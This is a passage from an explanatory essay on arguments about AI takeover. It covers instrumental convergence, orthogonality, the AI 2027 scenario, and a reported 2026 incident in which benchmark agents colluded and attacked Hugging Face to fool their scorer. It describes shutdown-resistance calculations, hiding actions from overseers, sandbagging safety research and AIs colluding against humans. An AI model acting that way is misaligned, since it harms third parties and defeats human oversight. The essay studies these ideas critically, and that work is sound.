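| Accept the risk of shutdown | 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 50 | 95 |
| Prevent shutdown, with no chance that the owners notice | 100 − 2 | 98 |
| Prevent shutdown, with a 20 percent chance that they catch it | 0.8 × 98 + 0.2 × 0 | 78.4 |

With no risk of detection, the machine disables the switch because doing so scores 98 rather than 95. It has no fear of death, and its calculation contains no term for survival. This is the most persuasive form of the argument for instrumental convergence, and it would work equally well if the goal were to make grains of sand instead of paperclips.

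With a 20 percent risk of detection, the same machine with the same goal leaves the switch alone. If *q* is the chance that the owners catch it, resistance pays only when

98(1 − *q*) > 95,

which means that *q* must be below 3/98, or about 3 percent. In Carlsmith's condition for a rational takeover attempt, this is the case in which the machine has no inhibitions and failure is worth exactly zero. It needs about a 97 percent chance of success, since it already does nearly as well by cooperating.

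The best choice changes with the assumptions. If the risk of shutdown is 50 percent, accepting it yields only 75 units, and resisting is better even with a 20 percent chance of detection. If the owners intend to replace the machine with an identical one that will finish the job, shutdown loses no paperclips, and the 2 units used to prevent it would be wasted. If the machine can hide its actions, *q* falls, which is why researchers who worry about power-seeking also worry about deception.

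Bostrom's conclusion applies to the extreme case Carlsmith described, in which success is nearly certain. In 2003 Bostrom supposed that the first superintelligence could probably stop any attempt to block its top goal. For such a machine *q* is about zero, and in the factory example it does better by resisting once the risk of shutdown exceeds 4 percent.

### Systems that let opportunities pass

Unusually, the machine in the example also works out the expected output of every available action and always takes the best one. Economists and computer scientists call this utility maximisation. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that a system can have a goal without maximising utility.

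Katja Grace, who wrote the essay for the research group AI Impacts, accepts that maximisers would be dangerous. If one person wants everything to be red and another wants everything to be a cube, making everything a red cube would satisfy both, but they would conflict once there wasn't enough energy for both projects. A maximiser has a reason to control anything that helps it achieve its goal, so almost any two maximisers will eventually conflict.

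No physical system can really maximise, because the calculation is too large. Grace uses the term "pseudo-agent" for anything that pushes towards a goal without maximising, and she places such systems along a rough spectrum. A thermostat is near one end, and a thermostat that also controls the windows is further along. A system that kept your room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit by buying research, influencing your culture and building a mining empire would be far beyond that. Humans are somewhere in between.

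She thinks many useful systems could sit near the thermostat's end. A house-tidying robot might run on a huge collection of reflexes, such as "if you are in the hallway, move north". It would reliably tidy the house, but it would never discover that it could tidy better by disabling its off switch, because none of its reflexes involves looking for new ways to tidy. In the factory example, such a system wouldn't compare 98 with 95.

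The same could hold for much cleverer systems. Grace pictures an AI that behaves like someone trying to make Walmart profitable. It forecasts demand and makes strategic plans, but it doesn't build technology to manipulate everybody's brains, because that isn't the kind of thing it learned to do. Buyers may well prefer such systems, just as employers often favour staff who predictably follow the rules over staff who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways.

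The usual answer is that inconsistent systems will tend to correct themselves. If a system's choices conflict, it does worse by its own standards, which gives it a reason to become more like a maximiser. Grace thinks there is some such pressure but doubts that it always makes preferences consistent. Her example is an agent that prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices a problem with the oranges and revalues them to match the pears, but its preferences are still circular. Experiments are needed to find out how strong the pressure is in real systems.

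Part of her essay has dated. One of the safer futures she sketched was an economy in which buyers mostly wanted systems that turn an input into an output, such as image generators, and had little use for systems that pursue goals. AI companies have since worked hard to build agents. But her central distinction doesn't depend on that scenario, because an agent can work on a task for days and still pass up most of the opportunities a maximiser would take.

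### What a theorem about goals can prove

Several researchers have tried to formalise instrumental convergence mathematically. A typical power-seeking theorem shows that most of the goals an agent might have in a simplified world favour actions that keep more options open. The proof assumes that the agent chooses the best action for its goal, so we can infer little from it about Grace's tidying robot.

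In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow examines the thesis using decision theory, the formal study of rational choice. He notes that Bostrom urges humility about what a superintelligence would want, but not about how it would pursue it. He therefore imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires we know nothing about, and considers what she would choose if they had been picked at random. He finds that rationality alone would give Sia certain biases, including towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping the desires she has.

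So Bostrom's thesis has some merit, but a bias only makes some choices more likely. In the factory example, disabling the switch removes the risk that the owners will shut the machine down, but introduces the risk that they will catch it. Even if we know the machine generally prefers to leave less to chance, we can't predict which option it will choose until we know the size of both risks.

Bostrom's thesis is about what an agent would gain by attaining something, which is easy to confuse with whether the agent should try to attain it. A machine that is certain to keep running will make more paperclips, but whether it should try to make certain of that depends on what it would have to give up in the attempt and what happens if it fails. A billion dollars would help nearly anyone with nearly any project, yet most people quite rationally never try to rob a bank.

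David Thorstad's distinction between having a motive to seek power and disempowering humanity as a result matters for the same reason. In all three rows of the table, the factory machine has some motive to disable its switch, in the sense that it would make more paperclips if nobody could turn it off. It acts on that motive in only one row, and even there it gains control of only a switch, which is much less power than control of a government.

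### OpenAI's agents and the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 the argument about machine aims gained a large body of empirical evidence. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was running tens of thousands of AI agents through ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent received a piece of software with a specified weakness and had to use that weakness to retrieve a hidden string of data, called a flag. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models and datasets.

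Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, investigated the incident. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Those 700 were the vast majority of the agents using the board by the afternoon of 11 July, so the other 500 did not necessarily refuse.

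Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it, rather than to steal the answers. The agents had already worked out how to generate the flag for any task, but they believed that the scorer would also check whether they had obtained it in the intended way. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never implemented this check.

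In a summary published the next day, Greenblatt (2026) lists some less common reasons for joining, including looking for solutions to particular tasks and wanting shared infrastructure or login credentials. He adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

The investigators inferred these motives from some 1,300 transcripts, which include the reasoning the agents wrote out as they worked. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Written reasoning is also an imperfect guide to what causes a model's behaviour. Still, the agents' actions over several days fit the reasoning well, and the investigators took no payment from OpenAI, although they accepted free use of its models.

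Even if none of the 700 agents literally had a motive, as Searle could still insist, they broke into a company's systems, and some had recognised beforehand that the attack was outside their assigned task. The attack was also a fair match for Hibbard's 2014 worry, since the agents were trying to interfere with the source of approval for their own work. It showed instrumental convergence on a modest scale, because login credentials are useful for many different tasks. However, the agents were after a passing score on a test, which is a much smaller aim than the one Bostrom gave his machine, and nothing in the findings on motive suggests that they wanted control over people.

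They didn't behave like simple maximisers either, since some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal account by one of the investigators, Cotra (2026) describes agents pressing one another to accept such sacrifices, and several volunteers ended their runs early. An agent concerned only with its own score, or determined to keep running, would not have done that. Bostrom had allowed for something like it in 2012, when he suggested that for software agents the survival of a shared goal might matter more than the survival of any individual.

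*The Hugging Face Incident* (2026), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, raises the question of whether such an agent would resist being switched off if that would prevent it from getting a good score. At least some agents would give up their own runs, as the volunteers did, but the volunteers did so to help the group cheat. Their sacrifices therefore don't show how they would have responded to a shutdown of the whole group, which would have ended the cheating.

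Cotra still finds the motives worrying. Six months earlier, in the typical known case of an AI system cheating on a test, a single agent edited the test or looked up the answers. Compared with that, she writes, the July attack "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The takeover she has in mind would begin inside the AI company and reach armies only much later, if at all. The figure is her personal impression, and nobody has a scale to check it against. Her more specific concern is that the agents made little effort to hide from people because they were trying to fool a scorer. She thinks they could easily have been stealthier had they focused on human investigators.

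## Bostrom's paperclip maximiser: can a superintelligence keep a foolish goal?

The paperclip maximiser is clever enough to outwit humanity, but it never gives up a goal that most people would find pointless. Searle and Boden doubted that a machine could have motives at all. Other critics accept that a machine could have goals, but doubt that anything so intelligent would keep this one.

### Pinker: brilliant and imbecilic at once

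The psychologist Steven Pinker made this charge in Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots* (2018), which he adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now*. He lists stories in which a machine carries out an order too literally. One told to maintain the water level behind a dam floods a town, and another told to maximise human happiness puts everybody on a dopamine drip. Pinker calls such stories self-refuting because they require engineers who can build an all-powerful machine but give it control of the universe without testing it, and a machine that can rewire brains but makes "elementary blunders of misunderstanding". He says that only a robot in a television comedy would respond to "Kill the light" by shooting it. He argues that working out what a speaker means is part of intelligence, so engineers couldn't build a superintelligence and forget to include this ability.

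This is a good objection to stories in which a machine misunderstands its orders. A system that took "make some paperclips" to mean "use up the planet" would presumably make similar mistakes when it dealt with suppliers or lied to inspectors, and people would probably catch it early.

But Bostrom's machine can understand the order perfectly well. In an example from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, summarised in the reading guide *Superintelligence 12*, a machine whose goal is to make people smile may know that its programmers didn't want it to tamper with anyone's facial muscles. It tampers with them anyway, because its goal is to produce smiles, not to do what the programmers had in mind. A tax lawyer may likewise know exactly what the legislators intended and still use the loophole, because her client pays her to save tax. Some of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026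 had also recognised that the attack was outside their task.

Pinker's second argument is that intelligence is choosing the action that best satisfies conflicting goals. But a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips has no conflict to settle, since human welfare isn't one of its goals. Pinker himself writes in the same article that goals are "extraneous to the intelligence", arguing that clever robots needn't aim to dominate anybody and could just as easily resemble the shmoos, comic-strip creatures that barbecue themselves for people to eat. If a brilliant machine can have a shmoo's goals, it's hard to see why it couldn't have a paperclip maximiser's.

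His point about the engineers is stronger, because somebody has to explain how the bad goal got into the machine. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) accepts that designers could easily go wrong if they had to write a goal as a simple formula, such as maximising the time people spend watching videos, but adds that we can't assume a superintelligence would need to be given its goals in such a crude form. This counts against stories in which a programmer types in one careless sentence, but less so against stories in which training produces a goal that nobody wrote down. The engineers in the second kind of story needn't be morons, because a system with the wrong goal may have reasons to hide it, as the same paper says.

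### What the orthogonality thesis claims

Bostrom calls his claim that intelligence and goals can vary independently the orthogonality thesis. He asks us to imagine a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, on the other. Nearly every point represents a possible agent. The few exceptions include very simple systems, which might not have room for a complicated goal, and minds that urgently want to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long.

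Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom can accept that, because the man could still be superb at planning for the other six days. Similarly, even if there are moral truths that every fully rational being would follow, a machine might be unable to grasp them and still be very good at achieving its goals.

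Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that very few pairings of intelligence and motive are impossible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes this from the claim that high intelligence is about equally likely to come with any motive. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) states the thesis modestly, saying that a system's intelligence doesn't guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare. This is enough to keep the paperclip story from being contradictory, but it gives us no reason to expect a paperclip maximiser.

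*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects even the modest version. It calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because perception, learning and reasoning evolved to help organisms survive, which makes evolved intelligence "inherently value-laden". This may well be true of animals, but engineers don't have to build machines the way evolution built animals. The argument also isn't very reassuring, because an intelligence shaped around its own survival could be more dangerous than one that cares only about paperclips.

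*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) rejects the view that a truly intelligent agent would also be wise. On that view, the agent would consider everyone its actions affect and avoid irreversible losses, because those people and losses could affect its chances of achieving any goal. This is partly right, since a paperclip maximiser that depended on its suppliers would have to consider their interests. But it would no longer have to once it could manage without them, which is when takeover stories become frightening.

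### Two meanings of "intelligence"

The most careful version of the charge comes from two philosophers, Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. They think the standard argument for existential risk (a risk to the survival of humanity) uses one word in two senses. With the senses marked, it reads:

1. AI with superhuman *general* intelligence is a realistic prospect, and people could not control it.
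2. Any level of *instrumental* intelligence can go with any goal.
3. Therefore superintelligent AI is an existential risk.

General intelligence is the kind humans have, which covers practically every subject, including ethics. Instrumental intelligence is the ability to find ways of reaching a given goal. Müller and Cannon think both premises are true as written here, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. Bales found the same fault in an argument about "power". Saying that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence doesn't help, because the second premise would then apply to only one part of the superintelligence.

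The argument would be valid if both premises were about the same thing, so they try each option. Suppose first that both are about general intelligence. The second premise then says that a mind better than ours at everything could have any goal whatever. But people do sometimes reconsider their goals. Somebody whose parents brought her up to count grains of sand could decide one day that it was a waste of her life, and we would expect a superintelligence to be at least as capable of this. To deny it, we would have to say one of four things about intelligent agents:

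- they can't reflect on their goals;
- they can, but wouldn't;
- they would reflect, but never change their goals;
- they would change their goals, but not act on the new ones.

Since humans sometimes reflect, revise and act accordingly, Müller and Cannon think that orthogonality would need "very substantial new arguments" here.

Now suppose both premises are about instrumental intelligence. Existing programs play chess and Go far better than any human, but they threaten nobody because they deal only with the game. To become dangerous, a chess program would have to consider the world beyond the board and work out that it has reason to avoid being switched off, like the one Omohundro imagined. Müller and Cannon regard this ability to step back and redefine the problem as a mark of general intelligence. They illustrate it with the difference between a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to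 carry out his orders, and a general, who may decide to lose a battle to win the war.

They imagine AlphaGo+++, a hugely improved Go program. The takeover story requires it to work out that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent, or that killing all humans would improve its chances of winning, but never to conclude that some things matter more than winning at Go. They can't find a principled reason for this limit. A machine that can think so far beyond the game could presumably also question whether winning matters most.

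They also consider two extra assumptions that might rescue the argument. The first is that no goal is better than any other, so there is nothing to reflect on. They say that people who warn of existential risk can then only mean that extinction is bad by their own standards. The second is that a machine might see what is right without being moved to do it. They doubt this is possible, and ask whether a machine without motivation would be dangerous at all. That question seems to merge two different cases, since a machine indifferent to morality may still be strongly motivated to win at Go.

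Müller and Cannon end by saying that they could be wrong, and that highly capable instrumental AI might do catastrophic damage even if it never became a general superintelligence.

### Häggström: one kind of intelligence is enough

The mathematician Olle Häggström replied within months in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), arguing that both premises need only instrumental intelligence. When Omohundro's chess program looks beyond the board, it does so to win at chess, using the same ability to find means in a larger part of the world.

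He rules out the first and last of the four possibilities. A superintelligence could think about its goals, because humans can. It would also act on whatever goals it had, because a machine's goal is by definition what it acts to achieve. He leaves open how often it would reflect on its goals.

When a superintelligence does reflect on its goal, he thinks it will usually keep it, for the reason Bostrom gave in his account of goal-content integrity. To decide whether to switch to preserving ecosystems, a paperclip maximiser needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and its only standard is the number of paperclips.

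Like Bostrom, Häggström allows for exceptions. He imagines a still more powerful machine that captures the paperclip maximiser and can read its code. It threatens to destroy the maximiser and every paperclip it comes across unless the maximiser adopts ecosystem preservation as its new goal. If the maximiser complies, the machine will make a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips, as big as Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden. The maximiser changes its goal at once, because doing so will result in more paperclips. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström had collected other such cases in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020). They concluded that the cases refute a strong version of the orthogonality thesis, that almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence in every environment, but not a weak version, that almost every such pairing is possible in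 some environment.

Häggström also responds to the point about AlphaGo+++. A thought may be accessible to a machine in the sense that the machine can consider it or in the sense that it can come to believe it. A superintelligence can consider any thought we can, but greater intelligence makes it less likely to believe false ones, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", then the claim that it is better to keep promises, other things being equal, is false, and a clever Go program will reject it.

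This answers the charge that the argument is invalid, because the word "intelligence" now has one meaning throughout. But the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the machine couldn't rise above its narrow view and see that ecosystems were worth more. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal had never been to maximise paperclips, but to maximise them until something worthier came along. He admits that this is slightly circular, since it assumes that a machine can have a fixed final goal. His answer also means that we could watch a machine make paperclips for ten years without knowing which of the two goals it had.

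### Could a master manipulator ignore morality?

The dispute is easiest to judge in a case where the machine has to think about ethics. Suppose an engineer is about to switch off AlphaGo+++, and it tries to talk her out of it so that it can go on winning. It has to predict that she will keep a promise to a colleague even when doing so disadvantages her, that an appeal to fairness will work better than a bribe, and that she would be horrified to learn what it plans to do next. To manipulate her reliably, it needs an excellent model of how she tells right from wrong. The machine therefore already has everything it would need to criticise its own goal.

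The superintelligence probably couldn't leave that goal entirely unexamined. It has good reason to predict what the engineer would think of the goal, so that it knows what to hide, and making that prediction means examining the goal by her standards. But it learns only a fact about her. Knowing that she would find the goal monstrous affects its plans in the same way as knowing when she goes home.

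In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, the philosopher Leonard Dung defends this separation of understanding from motive by pointing to the amoralist, a person who understands morality very well and doesn't care about it. Such a person might even be a professor of moral philosophy who gives excellent advice. So the manipulative machine is coherent. Müller and Cannon are right that it would be odd for a superintelligence never to think of the ethical objections, but it could think of them all and still pursue its goal.

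This verdict would change if moral truths existed independently of anyone's goals, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and anyone who knew them was bound to act on them. Häggström calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. He accepts that it would defeat most of his reasoning, but doubts that it is true. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, which Dung cites, 65 percent of specialists in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards objective moral truths, and 41 percent accepted or leaned towards internalism, the view that moral judgements necessarily motivate. We can't multiply these figures to get the share who hold both views because, as Dung notes, people who believe in objective moral truths are more likely to reject internalism.

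Dung thinks that even a strong form of internalism wouldn't protect us. If a machine says that killing is wrong and then kills everyone, an internalist will conclude that it never sincerely judged killing to be wrong. That settles how to describe the machine but does nothing to stop it. Even a machine that did follow the true morality might have no reason to preserve us. Häggström recalls a passage in which Bostrom supposes that only pleasure has value. A moral superintelligence might then turn all available matter, including human brains, into whatever produced the most pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom suggested letting it have almost the whole accessible universe and keeping the Milky Way for ourselves.

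Even if the manipulator is possible, real machines may be unlikely to resemble it. Dung discusses the philosopher Peter Railton, who suspects that people learn to respond to moral reasons and to other evidence together, partly on the grounds that psychopaths have some cognitive deficits as well as moral ones. If machines learn in the same way, a superintelligence without morals would be possible but unusual. But Dung also notes that developers can train a system to excel at earning almost any reward they specify, including silly ones. Some game-playing programs have learned to go round in circles forever because doing so earns points. He leaves open whether training on an arbitrary reward could also produce the broad competence that a superintelligence needs.

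Häggström credits Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, with the idea of picturing a machine's goal as something that may shift each time the machine reflects, until it settles. The goal can settle almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is right, while all machines end up with the same goal if the Tall Order is right. An intermediate possibility is that machines might settle on one of a limited number of goals, in which case designers would need to start the machine close to a good one. A takeover story requires only that at least one of these goals is bad for us.

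### Is intelligence a single quantity?

All of this assumes that a machine can become far more intelligent than we are overall. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Pinker doubts that this idea means anything. He describes intelligence as "a contraption of gadgets", each with knowledge of how to pursue certain goals in a certain domain. Finding a mate and simulating the climate take different knowledge, and a machine has to acquire each kind by dealing with the world, which takes time however fast it thinks. He thinks people instead imagine intelligence as a magic potion, of which animals have a little, humans more and future machines a limitless amount.

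Part of his case is out of date. He described the AI systems of the time as idiot savants with little ability to handle problems they weren't set up for, but a single language model can now write a contract, find a bug in a program and explain a joke. Still, a system can have many abilities without any of them being unlimited.

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, takes on the idea of limitless growth mathematically. He starts from Bostrom's own rough model of a system that improves itself, in which

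d*I*/d*t* = *O*/*R*.

Here *I* is intelligence, *O* is the effort put into improving it, and *R* is "recalcitrance", or how hard intelligence is to improve. If a more intelligent system puts in proportionally more effort while *R* stays the same, intelligence grows exponentially. Benthall points out that *R* may rise too, because the system will make the easy improvements first. Suppose that *I* starts at 1 and that *O* always equals *I*. With *R* fixed at 1, intelligence reaches about 22,000 after ten units of time. If *R* also always equals *I*, intelligence reaches 11 in the same time.

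To judge which is more realistic, he looks at prediction, which is useful for nearly any goal. A system can predict better by calculating more accurately, but only until its calculations are perfect. It can also calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware. It can't improve its starting assumptions just by thinking, since it needs evidence to know which ones are better. More data would also help, but it has to get that from the outside world. He concludes that a machine is unlikely to improve rapidly by rewriting its own code, though he says his argument isn't decisive.

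That seems right, but its scope is limited. It is a problem for the story in which a program becomes all-powerful overnight on a single computer, even before we consider the factories and materials it would need, but less of a problem if a company keeps supplying its system with new chips and data. A limit on prediction could also be far above human ability.

The best reply to Pinker is that a takeover doesn't require unlimited intelligence, or even superintelligence. Dung observes in a footnote that an AI system might overpower humanity by being better than people in a few strategically important domains. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) similarly argue that even if intelligence is just a collection of rules of thumb for particular tasks, a machine that had mastered the ones humans use would be dangerous. A system that was superhuman at hacking, persuasion and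 planning could be a serious threat even if it was bad at other tasks.

This more modest story avoids Pinker's objection, but its author can't assume that the AI would win. A system with only a few superhuman skills has weaknesses that people could exploit, so its chance of success, *p* in Carlsmith's condition, might be too low for an attempt to be worthwhile. The author would have to say which skills the system had and show that they were enough.

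## AI 2027: from control of a company to control of the physical world

*AI 2027* describes how an AI could come to command factories and armies, and it dates nearly every step. Most takeover stories leave those steps to the reader's imagination. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander published it in April 2025. Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, turned the group's forecasts into a story with two endings. In the "slowdown" ending, some people stay in charge. In the "race" ending, AI systems gain influence over one company, then two governments, and finally the land, weapons and industry that everyone depends on.

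### The race ending, step by step

The company in AI 2027 is OpenBrain, a fictional American firm whose Chinese rival, DeepCent, is never more than a few months behind. OpenBrain uses each of its AI systems to help build the next. By March 2027 it has Agent-3, which writes code better than any human engineer. By September it has Agent-4, which is better than any human at AI research, and OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of it that think about fifty times as fast as people.

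Agent-4 meets the first of the four requirements because it has aims that power would serve. Its training rewards success at hard tasks, but rewards honesty only where somebody can check it. It ends up with a mix of drives, which are roughly to continue its research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid shutdown. It is indifferent to people. In their notes to the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland say they are unsure of this and think such a system might well care about humans to some extent. They also suppose that individual copies don't mind being switched off, while the collective tries to preserve itself. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 behaved a little like this when several ended their own runs to help the others.

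Agent-4 plans to design a successor, Agent-5, that will be loyal to Agent-4 instead of to OpenBrain's written rules, and it deliberately does poor work on safety research that might expose the plan. The researchers become suspicious when Agent-3, which tests Agent-4, reports that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some safety tasks, as if they had been holding back. A whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo in October 2027. A committee of company and government officials then votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, largely because DeepCent is only two months behind.

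Agent-4 never escapes from its data centre. Older takeover stories often begin with an escape, but Kokotajlo and Lifland think the risk of detection would probably outweigh the benefits of escaping. As long as people trust the AI, they will keep giving it more to do.

Agent-5 gains the means to take over in stages. OpenBrain starts using it in November 2027, and by the end of the year it is advising cabinet officials, generals and the most powerful members of Congress. It wins influence by lobbying and trading favours, as people in Washington already do, rather than through hypnotic powers. AI 2027 says the plot would still work if Agent-5 were only as good at this as a typical corporate lobbyist. In December it could perhaps stage a coup, but people might still manage to shut it down, so it waits. Waiting raises *p*, the chance of success in Carlsmith's condition for a rational takeover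 attempt, and Agent-5 loses almost nothing by it.

During 2028 Agent-5 convinces the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons, while DeepCent's AI tells Beijing the same about the United States. The two systems have secretly agreed to support each other against the humans. Both governments create special economic zones in which an AI plans the factories and officials waive the usual rules. Human workers do much of the building at first, taking instructions through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of 2028 the zones produce a million robots a month. In 2029 the two countries end their arms race and replace both AI systems with a joint successor, Consensus-1, which supposedly serves both nations but really serves the two AIs.

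In AI 2027, the AIs take over their own upkeep last. By late 2029, only a few niche industries still have anything to sell to the robot economy. In mid-2030, Consensus-1 releases biological weapons to take the land people live on. Whether such an attack could kill everyone is a separate question. AI 2027 dates the loss of control much earlier, describing December 2027 as probably the last month in which humans had a plausible chance of deciding their future.

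Čapek's robots killed the only people who could make more of them. AI 2027 avoids this contradiction because Consensus-1 kills nobody until it no longer needs humans. The plot therefore requires a long period, from late 2027 to about late 2029, in which the AI systems still need human labour, mines and permission. The length of that period depends on how fast robots can multiply.

### From a million robots to a billion

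A million robots a month is less outlandish than it sounds. Kokotajlo and Lifland mention that Tesla's Shanghai factory makes 750,000 cars a year, each weighing about two tons. Twelve million robots a year would match the output of sixteen such factories by count. Reaching that rate within a year of starting would be difficult, but countries have converted car plants to war production before, and Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that a million superintelligences could convert factories about five times as fast as countries did in the Second World War.

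The growth required after that is larger. Nobody knows how many robots it would take to replace the human workforce, but if the number is about a billion, going from a million to a billion takes ten doublings, since 2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024. How long that takes depends entirely on the doubling time.

| Time per doubling | Time for ten doublings | A million at the end of 2028 becomes a billion in |
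|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 years | late 2038 |
| 7.6 months | 6 years 4 months | spring 2035 |
| 3 months | 2½ years | mid-2031 |
| 1.8 months | 1½ years | mid-2030 |

The zones might already have several million robots by the end of 2028, which would save two or three doublings.

The first row is the growth rate the authors give for a robot economy with no outside help. They expect trade with the human economy to make it faster, but they don't say by how much. The second row is based on Kokotajlo and Lifland's statement that growth in the story speeds up by about one and a half orders of magnitude, or roughly thirtyfold. The world economy now doubles about every twenty years, so that speedup means a doubling about every seven and a half months.

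At that rate, robot output would grow about fivefold between the end of 2028 and the middle of 2030, and the zones would make some 45 million robots in those eighteen months. That is about one robot for every 180 people, which would be a formidable army but is hard to reconcile with the story's early 2030, when the robot economy has filled every zone and large parts of the ocean. Counting robots understates the growth, because the zones put most of their capacity into building more capacity. Even so, the ending seems to require a doubling time of two or three months, which is much faster growth than AI 2027 says it depicts.

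*AI 2027* does discuss faster rates, pointing out that a modern car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year, that plants and insects can double in weeks, and that bacteria do so in hours. The car factory is the only industrial example, and it is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the weight that leaves it arrived as steel, glass, batteries and chips made in other plants. An economy that copies itself has to copy those plants too, along with the mines and power stations that supply them, and the slowest of these holds back the rest.

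People who build robots expect a much slower pace. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the speaker debating Ajeya Cotra expected it to take ten to twenty years to get from a working humanoid prototype to 100 million or a billion robots. Nautilus' *Are Humanoid Robots the End of Human Work?* describes a conference in China where thousands of robotics engineers attended a debate on whether humanoids would replace most human workers by 2050. The vast majority voted no before the debate, and even more voted no afterwards. Kenneth Goldberg of Berkeley, who also voted no, told the magazine that robots have become very good at backflips and running but aren't close to humans in dexterity.

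Since 2018, Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, has published predictions with specific dates and checked them every January. In 2018 he predicted that no robot would be able to help elderly people with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, before 2028. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A leading roboticist punctures the hype about self-driving cars* (2026), he now sees no general solution coming and thinks his forecasts overall were slightly too optimistic. He holds that having an idea is easy, making it work is hard, and deploying it at scale is even harder.

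The estimate in Asterisk is closer to the AI 2027 scenario than it looks. Going from one prototype to 100 million robots takes about 27 doublings, and going to a billion takes about 30. Doing that in ten to twenty years means doubling every four to nine months on average, which is at least as fast as the yearly doubling in AI 2027. The early doublings are much easier, since a workshop can go from one robot to two in a week. Still, the comparison suggests that the two sides disagree less about growth rates than about when the growth starts. The sceptic doesn't think a suitable prototype exists yet, while in AI 2027 mass production is under way by the end of 2028.

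The engineers' vote and Brooks's record concern an industry that humans run, so they don't settle what would happen with a superintelligence in charge. Goldberg's point about dexterity also matters less while people with headsets still do the delicate work. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, by Alexander, describes two kinds of bottleneck that sceptical futurists expect. Some, such as a shortage of computing power, would slow AI research. Others, such as regulation and the time it takes to build a factory, would slow the automation of the economy. Anyone who takes both kinds seriously will expect the process to take much longer. *AI 2027* argues that AI can get past the research bottlenecks first and will then be clever enough to shorten the others.

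### Kaveh: the world is not a chessboard

Shahin Kaveh, a physicist who writes science fiction, criticises extinction scenarios, mainly *AI 2027*, in the post *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* (Kaveh, 2026). He grants that superintelligence is possible but thinks the scenarios have their emphasis backwards, with tens of thousands of words on computer science and only two or three vague paragraphs on the killing. He argues that hauling enough material across the globe to build a machine civilisation would take a long time, and that nobody could prepare a synchronised worldwide attack without someone noticing.

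Kaveh also says that writers on AI safety sometimes treat the physical world as a chessboard, on which you can be sure a stronger player will beat you even if you can't predict how. "AI 2027" does use that comparison when it reaches October 2027, to explain why its uncertainty grows. But it also says that the exercise would lose much of its value if it just asserted that the AI would find a way, so it writes out the moves. Kaveh's complaint about proportion is still fair, since the attack that ends human history takes up one paragraph.

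His point about materials is strongest against the fastest growth rates. If ore has to spend weeks at sea and then pass through a refinery, a parts plant and an assembly line, an economy that depends on it can't double every few weeks. Such delays matter much less over a year, so they would hardly affect AI 2027's basic growth rate, but the events of 2030 seem to need something faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland anticipate the objection, saying that the robots would start with human mines and later open new ones, perhaps with machines that strip the seabed. They explain where the material might come from, but not how quickly it would arrive.

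The point about detection is less convincing. Agent-5 builds its factories openly, because governments ask for them and Wall Street pays for them, and hides only what it intends to do with them. Consensus-1 does have to hide the physical preparation of its biological weapons, but by then the people who might investigate rely on it for advice.

Kaveh argues against extinction within the decade or the foreseeable future, which does not rule out a takeover. In AI 2027, humans lose control before the zones have built a single robot. If the robots then took ten years to multiply instead of two, the AI systems would depend on people for longer. They would have to keep alive anyone they needed, and people would have more chances to discover the plot and reverse it. Whether people could reverse it depends on who commands the armed forces.

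### Who would hand over the weapons?

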